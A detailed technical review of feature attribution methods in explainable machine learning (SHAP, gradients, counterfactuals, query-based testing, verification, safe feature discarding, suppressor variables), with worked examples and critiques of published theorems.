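An informative explanation may still be useless. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant on each cell of a known grid. With ten features and ten intervals for each, the grid has ten billion cells. The proof uses a sample with at least one input in every cell except the one containing the example being explained, and shows that the scores rule out some combinations of outputs across all of these inputs. Meeting the definition of informative is a minimum requirement, and doesn't establish whether a person could use the explanation to answer their own question.

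The negative results have the opposite problem, because they don't count information about probabilities. The anchor with 95% precision counts as uninformative, even though most people would want to know that a randomly chosen applicant who satisfies the rule has a 95% chance of getting the same decision.

The definition doesn't account for this because it allows the alternative model to depend on which new inputs come up. A trained model is fixed before the new inputs are drawn, so its SHAP scores reveal more than the definition suggests. If the scores imply that the average output is 0, and outputs lie between −1 and 1, the chance that 1,000 random inputs have an average output above 0.1 is less than 1%. For any set of outputs on those inputs, some deep tree with the same SHAP scores would produce them, but the lender's tree is very unlikely to produce outputs that average above 0.1.

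This objection is weaker against the result for gradients. Without some idea of which models are likely, we can't use the slope at one point to work out the probability of anything at another.

The framework also covers only tabular data. For images, Günther and colleagues cite earlier findings that gradients often look like noise in ordinary networks but are easier to interpret in networks trained to resist small changes to the input. This fits their theorem, since such training discourages abrupt changes in output. They leave closer investigation to future work.

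Finally, users may know more about a trained model than which class it belongs to. Knowing that it fits the training data doesn't make its gradients reliable, because the model can still wiggle between the data points. But a bank might have tested hundreds of models from the same training procedure and found that gradients correctly predicted the effect of a small raise 95% of the time. That record would be a reason to trust the next gradient, although it wouldn't rule out a wiggle. The 2025 version goes too far when it calls current explanations "meaningless" unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

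### Reporting complexity with the explanation

Günther and colleagues advise developers to publish explanations together with evidence of how simple or robust the model is, or to state the region in which each explanation holds. Every decision tree in use has a finite depth, which its developer can look up. The negative results apply to users who don't know this depth, so disclosing it can make the same explanation informative.

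A limit on how fast the slope can change is more useful the smaller it is. If the slope is 1 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, any increase in the feature smaller than 0.5 is certain to raise the output. If the slope can change by up to 1,000 per unit, this is certain only for increases smaller than 0.002.

Günther and colleagues later put this advice into practice with explanation cards. One card explains a loan rejection by a decision tree trained on German credit data. The applicant has no savings, and the counterfactual is to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card also states that this remains valid for larger savings, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a stated region of stability is informative, and suggest that cards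 could help developers of high-risk systems meet the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act.

A similar theorem holds for SHAP scores that come with a region and a limit on how much each score can vary within it. Because the scores sum to the model's output minus a fixed baseline, this also limits how much the output can vary. If there are three features and each score varies by at most 0.02, every output in the region is within 0.06 of the prediction. This bound on the output would be informative even without the scores, and it can be small only where the model is nearly constant.

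As a further check, their card for a doctor using a heart disease model therefore plots the SHAP scores for age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours, along with the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk when age varies and the other features stay fixed. For one patient, the SHAP scores rise with age among the neighbours, but the patient's own predicted risk falls as age increases. The wide gap between the largest and smallest changes is a warning not to rely on the SHAP plot. This warning comes from running the model on altered patient data, which the doctor could do without computing any SHAP scores.

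## What does it cost to query the model directly?

Anyone who can run a model can learn how it behaves near an example without computing attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues propose evaluating the model at many nearby inputs, and they prove how many evaluations, or queries, are enough to detect a spurious feature. That number depends heavily on exactly what one wants to know about the model.

### Sampling near the example

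Suppose a diagnostic model outputs zero on an image, and an engineer wants to know whether the model responds when the $p$ pixels of a watermark each get brighter by up to $\delta$. Under the null hypothesis, no such change raises the output above zero. Under the alternative, at least one combination of changes raises it to $\varepsilon$ or more. The test draws $n$ combinations at random, with each pixel's change uniform between 0 and $\delta$, and rejects the null hypothesis if any output is above zero.

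The test never rejects a model that satisfies the null hypothesis, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity depends on a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which here means that the output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any one pixel. If the output reaches $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must also be above zero wherever every pixel is within $\varepsilon/L$ of its value at that point. This region is a cube with sides of $2\varepsilon/L$, and the test samples from a box with sides of $\delta$. A random draw lands in the cube with probability $(2\varepsilon/L\delta)^p$, so Theorem D.1 gives

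$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}.$$

Theorem 5.1 is the version for a single pixel. In the main text, its test rejects only if an output exceeds $\varepsilon$, which would miss a model whose highest output is exactly $\varepsilon$. The formal version in the appendix uses zero as the threshold. To catch decreases as well, the engineer can reject if any output differs from the output at the example.

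Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten pixels, a Lipschitz constant of 1, brightness changes of up to 5% and output changes of at least 1%. Each draw has a $0.4^{10}$ chance, or about 1 in 9,500, of landing in the cube. They state that roughly 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity of over 90%, though the formula gives about 22,000. Reaching 90% would take 5 evaluations with one pixel and about 210 million with twenty.

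### A peak in the corner

The formula assumes that the whole cube lies inside the box. Suppose instead that the output peaks at a corner of the box, where all ten pixels have brightened by the full 5%. Only half the cube's width is then inside the box in each of the ten directions, so the part inside is $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, of the cube. The chance of hitting it falls to $0.2^{10}$, about 1 in 9.8 million.

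Reaching 90% sensitivity then takes about 22 million evaluations. With 22,000, the test would detect such a model only about 0.2% of the time. Sensitivity must hold for every model in the alternative, so the corner case determines it, and the correct formula uses $\varepsilon$ instead of $2\varepsilon$.

Many models that peak in the corner are much easier to detect. If the output rises steadily with every pixel, it is above zero throughout the box, so a single evaluation finds the response. The difficult model stays at zero until all ten pixels are close to their maximum.

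A grid works better than random sampling in this case. Dividing each pixel's range into three equal parts and testing the middle of each puts every possible value within 0.0084 of a tested value, less than the 0.01 that the Lipschitz constant allows. Testing all combinations takes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ evaluations and gives a specificity and sensitivity of 1.

| Pixels | Printed formula, 90% sensitivity | Corner included, 90% sensitivity | Grid, 100% sensitivity |
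|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 22 million | 59,049 |
| 20 | 210 million | 220 trillion | 3.5 billion |

### Why no test can avoid the exponential cost

Theorem D.2 limits what any test can achieve with $n$ queries, even if it chooses each query in light of earlier answers and also sees gradients:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 + \frac{n}{\lfloor L\delta/2\varepsilon \rfloor^{p}},$$

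where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof divides the box into separate cubes and considers models that are zero everywhere except for a pyramid of height $\varepsilon$ in one cube. With few queries, a test must leave most of the cubes unvisited, and a model with its pyramid in an unvisited cube gives the same answers as a model that is zero everywhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe their sampling test as nearly optimal, but the printed lower bound is weak in their own example. $L\delta/2\varepsilon$ is 2.5 there, which rounds down to 2, so the bound implies only that a test with specificity 1 and sensitivity 0.9 needs at least 922 queries.

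A small change to the proof gives a much better bound. Three pyramids fit along each pixel's range if their peaks are at 1%, 3% and 5%, with half of the last one outside the box. There are then 59,049 possible pyramids, and detecting 90% of them takes at least 53,145 queries. No test can therefore meet the guarantee in the example with 20,000 queries, and the grid is close to the best possible.

The grid still becomes impractical quickly. For a watermark of 100 pixels, it would need about $5 \times 10^{47}$ evaluations.

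The engineer needs this many evaluations because pixels can interact, and a pyramid model responds only when all the pixels take particular values together. If the engineer knows that the model is a sum of one-pixel functions within the box, 31 evaluations are enough for ten pixels: one at the example, and three for each pixel with the other pixels left unchanged. This works because the ten functions share a single limit on steepness. If together they can change the output by 1%, at least one of them must be nonzero over a stretch long enough to include one of its three test values.

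The counterexamples in the proof of Theorem 3.3 are also sums of one-feature functions, so running the models can easily distinguish those that are hardest to tell apart by their SHAP scores. Evaluations at 0 and 0.1 are enough to distinguish the earlier rising and falling models.

### Recourse is cheaper

The recourse task compares two averages, the output after an increase and the output after a decrease. Averages are much easier to estimate than the largest change anywhere in a box. Suppose outputs are between 0 and 1, and the true averages differ by $g$. If an adviser samples $m$ increases and $m$ decreases at random, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of sample averages, gives

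$$\Pr(\text{the sample averages are in the wrong order}) \le e^{-mg^2}.$$

For a gap of 0.05, about 1,200 evaluations on each side keep this probability below 5%. Specificity and sensitivity are then both at least 0.95 for every model with a gap of that size or more. The adviser doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, and the number of evaluations doesn't depend on the number of features. Comparing "raise income and pay off debt" with its opposite takes as many evaluations as comparing a higher income with a lower one.

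Halving the gap to 0.025 requires four times as many evaluations. Definition 3.7 sets no minimum gap, so no fixed number of evaluations gives a useful guarantee for every model the definition covers. An adviser therefore has to decide which differences are too small to matter. If the applicant already has a particular change in mind, the adviser can run the model on the changed application.

An engineer can reduce the number of queries the watermark question needs by making it about an average too, as Bilodeau and colleagues did in their experiments when they measured the output's variance. The engineer can instead ask what share of the possible changes affect the output. If 59 random changes leave the output the same, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of changes affect it, whether the watermark has ten pixels or 10,000.

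*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue et al., 2025) uses this kind of sampling to test explanations. It treats the highest-scoring features as the explanation, hides the rest, and measures how often the predicted class stays the same when a few hidden features are revealed. In one example, a network recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from only the patches of a photograph that LIME selected, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

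By their formula, it takes 738 samples to estimate the share of additions that preserve the prediction, with 95% confidence and an error of at most 5 percentage points. They also present a test that needs only 59 samples and describe it as certifying "hard stability", meaning that no addition changes the prediction, but their theorem establishes only that exceptions are rare.

Rare exceptions matter when someone might deliberately search for a change that fools the model. The pyramid in the corner affects about one in ten million random changes, so an engineer worried only about ordinary variation between X-rays could ignore it.

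### An unknown limit on steepness

The guarantee for the watermark test depends on the assumed Lipschitz constant. If the true constant is 2 instead of 1, a response can fit into a region half as wide, so the grid needs six values per pixel, or about 60 million evaluations for ten pixels. Queries alone can't establish the constant, because there could always be a steep spike between the tested inputs.

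Someone with access to the network's weights can try to calculate its Lipschitz constant, but Jin and colleagues note that this is often intractable and that good approximations are difficult. One alternative is to smooth the model by averaging its outputs over many randomly masked copies of the input. With suitably chosen masks, the smoothed model has a known Lipschitz constant. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so a hospital would have to use that model for its diagnoses. Heavy smoothing also makes the model less accurate.

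Choosing queries one at a time can reduce the number needed. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) studies the related problem of finding a function's maximum and proving that the answer is nearly right. The number of queries depends on the function and appears to fall as the assumed Lipschitz constant gets closer to the true one.

In the watermark example, suppose the output at the centre of the box is −0.02. No point in the box is more than 0.025 from the centre, so the output can't exceed 0.005 anywhere, and one evaluation rules out a rise of 0.01. A model that ignores the watermark takes more evaluations. Its output is zero everywhere, so each evaluation rules out a rise only within a small cube, and the engineer has to cover the whole box with these cubes.

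### Inputs that never occur

Changing ten watermark pixels independently mostly produces speckled patches that no hospital's scanner would print, so the engineer may not need to know how the model responds to them. A more realistic test fades or darkens the whole watermark, which varies one number, its opacity, instead of ten. If the change in opacity alters each pixel by at most 5%, three evaluations are enough under the same Lipschitz constant, but they give no guarantee about other patterns.

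Features in tables cause a similar problem. If a lending model uses income, debt and the ratio between them, changing income alone describes an applicant who can't exist, so the adviser has to update the ratio as well. When the relationship is less exact, as with income and savings, the adviser has to decide which combinations are plausible, because queries only show what the model does with an input, not whether anyone could have those features.

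### Masking parts of an image

Bilodeau and colleagues cite several methods that alter parts of an image and observe the effect on the output. Fong and Vedaldi's method learns a blurring mask that changes the class probability. XRAI looks for the regions that affect this probability most. *RISE* (2018) runs the model on randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, weighted by the model's confidence in each copy. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, such methods do better than SHAP and integrated gradients in tests on many tasks, but it is still unclear mathematically when they are reliable.

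A search for an influential mask can give strong evidence only if it finds one. If blurring the watermark changes the diagnosis, the model certainly responds to that blur, and anyone can confirm this by running the model twice, with and without the blur. A search that finds nothing may have missed an effective mask.

RISE takes a lot of computation for an attribution method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that it typically needs thousands of masks, with one model run for each, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000. But 4,000 runs is still far fewer than a grid over even ten pixels would need, because RISE estimates an average. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a pixel's score is essentially the model's mean output over the masks that leave the pixel visible. If half of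 4,000 masks leave it visible, then by Hoeffding's inequality the estimate is within about 0.03 of the true mean with 95% probability, however many pixels the image has.

RISE therefore has a guarantee for the quantity it estimates, but that quantity doesn't answer the engineer's question. If the masks hide pixels independently, a pixel that has no effect on the model's output gets a score equal to the model's average output over all masks, which can be well above zero. The masked images also have large parts missing, and the model's outputs on them don't determine how its output changes when a watermark gets 5% brighter.

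### Guarantees from fewer queries

Some recent query-based methods come with proofs of accuracy. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) presents a method for finding the $k$ features that best determine a model's decisions across a population. The method tries to minimize how often two random inputs that agree on those features get different decisions. The number of queries grows almost linearly with the total number of features, but with yes-or-no features, it roughly quadruples for each feature added to the explanation.

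The method is good at finding interactions. In one set of tests, the model's output depended on whether an even or odd number of hidden features were switched on, so knowing only some of them did not help predict the output. The method found the best set in all 130 runs, with up to 128 features in total. A greedy method that adds one feature at a time succeeded in 7 of the 120 runs with at least two hidden features.

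The results on real data support Koriche and Bounia's method less strongly. On nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy method. But the greedy method's error was never more than 0.018 above the best possible, and it finished in a fraction of a second. Koriche and Bounia's method took 4 to 41 minutes for five-feature explanations on the five datasets they report in detail.

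By Koriche and Bounia's formula, a five-feature explanation for a model with 20 yes-or-no features takes about 35 billion queries. Such a model has only 1,048,576 possible inputs, so evaluating it on all of them would take far fewer queries and give an exact answer. The guarantee in their experiments was also loose. It was for an error within 0.35 of the best possible, when the error can never exceed 0.5, and the runs used only 1% of the samples that the proof requires. With about 60 features, where trying every input is impossible, they report that runs take several hours and that the guarantee holds trivially.

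*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* provides a guarantee for individual predictions. It fits a linear function of at most $k$ yes-or-no features, whose contributions add up to the prediction. The number of samples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, and going from 100 features to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm. The guarantee again concerns an average, here the model's average squared deviation from the prediction over random inputs that the linear function gives the same value as it gives the example, so the deviation at a particular input can still be large.

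### Using the network's weights

Proving that no change in a large box affects the decision usually requires access to the model's internals. Verification software uses a network's weights to calculate limits on its outputs over the whole box. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the software splits the problem into smaller cases. The user doesn't have to supply a Lipschitz constant.

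The problem is NP-hard in general, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, although *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid recent progress. *FAME* (2026) notes that exact methods quickly become intractable for realistic networks. Approximate methods never certify a false claim but can fail to certify a true one.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tested how far this approach scales. Its largest network had about 230,000 ReLU units. For three images of handwritten digits, the software proved that on average about 327 of the 784 pixels could all change by up to a quarter of the brightness range without changing the predicted digit. This took about 74 minutes per image. Checking a grid with just two values for each of those pixels would take more than 10^98 evaluations.

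For another 249 pixels, the software reached its time limit without an answer. Training had also made the network robust to such changes, so an ordinary network of this size could be harder to verify. On their larger networks, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban report average times per image of 10 minutes to just under two hours for their new type of explanation, and 45 minutes to over seven hours for the standard type.

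### People who cannot run the model

A rejected applicant usually can't query the lender's model at all, let alone 2,400 times. They receive one decision and perhaps one explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers whether many such people, or an auditor acting for them, could pool their decisions and explanations and check them for consistency. The number of queries this takes can be impractically large when there are many features. The size of the region each explanation covers is crucial, because people can check an explanation only against decisions for others in the same region.

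Explanations can still reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, if the auditor trusts them. *XAudit* (2022) finds that the reduction varies greatly between types of explanation and can be small in the worst case, but that it was significant on average for every type tested. A lender could also run the queries itself and give the applicant the results, such as the approval probability at several higher incomes. This would answer the applicant's question without giving them access to the model.

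## Can an attribution be designed for a specific task?

Most attribution methods began as a formula or a list of axioms, and people found uses for the scores afterwards. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that researchers instead state the task first, define success, and then look for a method that provably succeeds. This approach yields methods such as querying the model directly and the sets of recourse directions that Fokkema and colleagues suggested. It can also repair an existing attribution method.

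### Discarding features with small scores

Scientists who rank features by their average absolute SHAP value across a dataset may want to drop those with small averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) worked out when a small average justifies dropping a feature.

A feature counts as safe to discard over a set of inputs if the model gives exactly the same output for any two inputs in the set that differ only in that feature.

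This task is easier than the one in Theorem 3.3 because the user has a score for every row of the data. In an additive model, such as the rising and falling ones, a feature scores zero on every row only if its own function is constant on the data. Additive models therefore no longer work as counterexamples, which now require interactions between features.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a computer to find a model for data on a ring in the plane. The model's output on the ring clearly depends on both features, yet feature 1 has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every point there. This is possible because SHAP runs the model on mixtures of different data points, and many of these mixtures fall in the hole or outside the ring. To find suitable outputs for those regions, they divided the plane into a grid. SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs, so a standard optimisation program could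 hold feature 1's SHAP values on the ring at zero while maximising the difference between the outputs at two points that differ only in feature 1.

A smaller example shows how the cancellation works. Suppose the data contain only three equally common kinds of row, and the model gives the outputs below.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Occurs in the data? | Output | SHAP value of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
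| −1 | 0 | Yes | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | No | 5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | No | −5 | −3 |

On the data, the output equals feature 1. Take the row $(1, 0)$. If feature 1 switches first, feature 2 still has a random baseline value, which is 0 two thirds of the time and 1 otherwise. The output then averages $\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times (-5) = -1$, which is 1 below the baseline average of 0. If feature 1 switches second, feature 2 is already 0, and the output rises from an average of 0 to 1, so this contribution of $+1$ cancels the $-1$ from the other order.

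By completeness, feature 2 gets all the credit. A scientist who kept feature 2 and dropped feature 1 could no longer tell the first row from the third, although the model outputs −1 for the first and 1 for the third.

### Including the combinations that never occur

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as every combination of values that the features take individually, which is all six rows in the example. Their Theorem 6 shows that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the feature is safe to discard there. A feature that meets this condition is also safe to discard on the real data, which the extended support includes. In the table, feature 1 has scores of 3 and −3, so it is not safe to discard on the extended support.

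With two features the proof takes a few lines. Let $h(x_1)$ be the average output when feature 1 is fixed at $x_1$ and feature 2 is random, let $r(x_2)$ be the average output when feature 2 is fixed and feature 1 is random, and let $c$ be the average output on the baseline. Then

$$\phi_1(x) = \tfrac12\big[f(x) + h(x_1)\big] - \tfrac12\big[r(x_2) + c\big].$$

If this is zero for every combination, then $f(x) + h(x_1) = r(x_2) + c$. Averaging both sides over feature 2 with $x_1$ fixed turns the left side into $2h(x_1)$ and the right side into a constant, so $h$ is constant. Then $f(x)$ equals $r(x_2)$ plus a constant and doesn't depend on feature 1. The averaging uses the equation at combinations that may never occur in the data, so zero scores on the data alone are not enough.

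With more features, SHAP averages over many sets of features, and the order of averaging matters if the features are dependent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues handle this using Lie algebra, a branch of mathematics that studies operations whose order matters.

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so Theorem 11 covers small ones. It uses the extended distribution, which draws each feature independently from its own values in the data, both as the baseline and as the source of the examples. Suppose the model has $d$ features, its outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute SHAP value is at most $\varepsilon$. Then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

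$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] \le d^2\varepsilon.$$

The factor $d^2$ makes this bound weak. A function that always returns 1/2 has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so with ten features the theorem improves on that only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0025. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.01, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.0001.

The proof contains a tighter bound than the theorem states. It first shows that the mean squared difference is at most $d^2$ times the average squared SHAP value, and then replaces the squares with absolute values, which are larger for scores below 1. If a model has ten features and one feature's scores never exceed 0.01 in absolute value, the bound with squares is at most 0.01, while the published bound can be as high as 1. Users would get a stronger guarantee from the same scores by averaging their squares instead of their absolute values.

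### Shuffling the columns

Exact SHAP values take too long to compute for most models, so people estimate them with KernelSHAP. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' fix is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before running KernelSHAP. The shuffled table then supplies both the baseline and the rows to explain. In a large table made up of the three kinds of row above, about two in nine shuffled rows would be $(-1, 1)$ or $(1, 1)$, the combinations that reveal feature 1.

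Theorem 12 gives a guarantee for this procedure. The bound becomes $d^2(\varepsilon + \eta)$, where $\eta$ measures how far the table's averages are from their limits as the table grows. The guarantee holds even if KernelSHAP isn't close to the true SHAP values.

The procedure limits the average error over shuffled rows, but the error on real rows can be much larger. Suppose two features are always equal and take 100 equally common values. Only 1% of the shuffled combinations are possible in real data, so the average error on real rows could be 100 times the average over shuffled rows. The procedure can also keep an unnecessary feature. If the model relies on one of the two identical features, that feature can get a large score, although its copy could replace it on every real row.

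Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that better ways to eliminate features exist, and say their goal was a sound version of a common practice. One direct alternative is to take a shuffled row, replace the feature with another random value from its column, and run the model before and after. Half the mean squared change in output is exactly the smallest error that any replacement model that ignores the feature could have on shuffled data. This method requires no SHAP values and has no factor of $d^2$.

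### How a finite sample can be enough

These guarantees are consistent with Günther and colleagues' result that no finite number of SHAP explanations is informative for trees of unlimited depth. That result doesn't apply to Theorems 6 and 11 because they use scores from the whole extended distribution, not from a finite list. Theorem 12 uses a finite table, but its error term $\eta$ depends on the model. For any given table, some deep tree behaves one way on mixtures of the table's rows and another way everywhere else, which makes $\eta$ large for that tree.

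A finite sample can still support a conclusion about a model trained before the sample was drawn. Suppose a feature's exact SHAP values are zero at 30,000 independent draws from the extended distribution. With 95% confidence, at most about one input in 10,000 has a nonzero score. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, no score can be larger than 1 in absolute value, so the average absolute score is at most about 0.0001. With ten features, the mean squared difference between the model and some function that ignores this feature is then at most 0.01. Someone who saw the draws first could build a tree that violates this bound, and Günther and colleagues' definition allows for that case.

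### Baselines close to the example

For questions about local behaviour, the obvious thing to change is the baseline, since the proof of Theorem 3.3 fails if all of it is inside the range under study. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives each baseline input $X$ a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the example in the absent features:

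$$w(X) = \exp\!\big(-D(x, X)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A very large bandwidth gives back ordinary SHAP.

One of their examples is a model of daily bike rentals, applied to a day with a temperature of 0.82 on a scale where the median day is 0.50. Ordinary SHAP gives temperature a positive score, because warm days have more rentals than average. With a small bandwidth, the score is negative. The correlation between temperature and rentals is 0.47 across all the data, but −0.08 among days within 0.05 of this one. The local correlation only mildly supports the negative score, because it is weak and describes the data, not the model.

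The theorem still applies to Neighbourhood SHAP, because its weights never reach zero, but distant inputs have much less influence than in ordinary SHAP. Suppose the example is at 0, the data are uniform between −1 and 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. Only about 0.5% of the weighted baseline is more than 0.2 from the example. To change the score by 1, the rising model's slope to the right of 0.2 would have to change by about 20,000, compared with 6.25 for ordinary SHAP. Setting the weights to zero beyond 0.2 would remove the influence of distant inputs entirely.

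Even then, the score may not show which way the output moves. With the baseline cut off at 0.2 on both sides, the rising and falling models both score zero, because each returns 0 at the example and averages 0 around it. For a straight line, the score is the slope times the distance from the feature's local average, so its sign also depends on which side of the example has more data. In the bike example, most of the nearby days are probably cooler, so a negative score suggests that rentals fall as hot days get hotter.

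Putting the whole baseline on one side solves this problem. An adviser could compare an applicant with a hypothetical one who earns slightly less but is otherwise identical. SHAP and integrated gradients would both attribute the entire difference between the two outputs to income, but the adviser could also find that difference by running the model twice.

A local baseline has other drawbacks. The scores add up to the gap between the prediction and a neighbourhood average, so they no longer explain why a prediction differs from the population average. They shrink to zero as the bandwidth does. The user has to choose a bandwidth and a distance measure, and the scores are less stable where data are sparse. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted the outputs of boosted trees near an example. Small bandwidths did better than large ones on four datasets, but the advantage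 was smaller with more features, probably because distances mean less in high dimensions. The researchers recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths, which needs no extra model runs because only the weights change.

### Correctness and suppressor variables

All the tasks so far concern the model, but many users of attributions want to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that current methods fail these users because researchers never defined what a correct explanation would be.

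Their main evidence comes from suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions but are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a disease depends on how far a person's blood pressure is above normal for their age, but not on age itself. If normal blood pressure rises from 115 at age 30 to 135 at age 70, a reading of 140 is 25 above normal at 30 but only 5 above normal at 70. A good model has to subtract the effect of age, so age gets a nonzero score. A doctor who concluded from the score that age is related to the disease would be wrong.

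Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for such conclusions, called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a feature a significantly nonzero score only when the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They report that the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations lack it.

Their simplest example shows why no method that uses only the model can have this property and remain useful. The first feature equals the outcome minus the second, and the second is unrelated to the outcome. The best model adds the two features, which recovers the outcome exactly. Suppose instead that the features are independent and the outcome is their sum. The best model is the same, but both features are now associated with the outcome. Whether the second feature should get a score therefore depends on the data and can't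 be determined from the model alone.

The property also conflicts with what an engineer needs. The blood pressure model responds to the age entered on a form, so an engineer checking for that response needs age to have a nonzero score. A scientist checking whether age is associated with the disease needs the score to be zero, because there is no association. One score can't meet both needs, which is a strong argument for choosing the task before the method.

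Clark and colleagues describe how, in 2019, Lapuschkin and others saw that an attribution for a classifier of cars and horses highlighted a photographer's watermark, and then found that the watermark was specific to one class. They established the link between watermark and class by checking the images, since the attribution could also have highlighted a suppressor. Many people nonetheless took the case as proof that attributions reveal what a model has learned.

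The statistical association property is only a necessary condition for correctness in scientific discovery. A method that gives every feature a score of zero satisfies it, so a full definition of correctness would need to include other conditions.

### Explanations as statistics

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares an explanation to a statistic such as a mean or median. A mean reduces a dataset to one number, and an explanation reduces a complicated function to a few. Either is useful only if people know which question it answers.

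By this standard, a counterfactual explanation does well, because it answers the question of what would have to change to get a different prediction. Bordt and colleagues think feature attributions do badly. Attribution methods are all supposed to show which features are important, but they give very different answers, so they can't all be capturing the same idea. By contrast, mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several definitions of computability that turned out to be equivalent, which convinced people that they had found the right concept.

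Disagreement between methods shows that "importance" is too vague, but it doesn't show that each score lacks a meaning. For example, a SHAP value has a clear meaning in an additive model. Despite this objection, the recommendation that researchers state the specific question for each method still holds.

Bordt and colleagues add that people should use a direct measure of a property if one exists. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier is fair should compute a fairness measure instead of checking whether the attribution score for race is zero. They also doubt that testing attribution methods on benchmark datasets can supply a missing interpretation. People choose between the mean and the median by knowing what each one measures, not by comparing them on sample distributions, and they still often misread simple statistics such as p-values.

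### Keeping linearity and dropping completeness

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that if an attribution satisfies completeness and linearity and gives unused features a score of zero, its scores for a nearly linear model must be close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The error depends on how sharply the model curves. Because these axioms leave little freedom, the paper keeps only linearity, in the more common form that covers all models.

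Its building blocks are functions that return 1 inside a box and 0 outside. One chooses scores for these and adds them up to get scores for any continuous model. With two features between 0 and 1, one natural choice gives

$$\phi_1(x) = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy,$$

the average output when feature 1 keeps its value and feature 2 varies. This is the quantity shown in a partial dependence plot, a common chart of a feature's average effect. It makes a poor test of whether a model uses a feature, because a model that always returns 5 gives both features a score of 5.

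More generally, any linear attribution that changes little when the model changes little is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, with positive and negative weights spread over the possible inputs. Designing such an attribution means choosing the weights. For recourse, one can give positive weight to the values an applicant could reach by increasing the feature, and negative weight to the values below the current one:

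$$\phi_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ increases}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ decreases}\big].$$

The sign of this score correctly answers Bilodeau and colleagues' recourse question for every model, apart from ties. For the earlier function $100t^3 - t$ at 0, the score is 0.2, which correctly favours an increase even though the slope there is negative. The score is linear but not complete, so Theorem 3.3 doesn't apply. An adviser would estimate the score by sampling, exactly as in a direct query.

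A linear attribution can't rule out that a model depends on a spurious feature. It is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, and any such sum can cancel to zero even when the output varies. For example, the recourse score is zero for $t^2$ at 0, although the output rises in both directions. An engineer checking whether a model responds to a watermark needs a nonlinear quantity that can't cancel, such as the variance of the output or its largest change.

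### Measuring whether decisions improve

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation by the decisions people make with it. This requires specifying the possible actions, the unknown facts and the payoff for each combination. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if it finds none, and between 0 and 1 if the doctor doesn't perform it. An explanation's value is how much it improves the average payoff.

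They prove that an ideal decision maker who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because software computes the explanation from those two things. Explanations can help only people who don't make full use of that information. The proof assumes that the decision maker knows how features, predictions and outcomes are related. It doesn't cover an auditor who is unsure which model is in use, since two models can have the same prediction for the same input but different explanations.

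Guo and colleagues suggest measuring three things before trusting an explanation: how much an ideal decision maker could gain from the features, how much of that gain people miss on their own, and how much the explanation helps them in a randomised experiment. They applied this to data from two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (interval 3 to 10), so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words LIME chose. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and 1 points. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgments had missed, which a small pilot study could have shown in advance.

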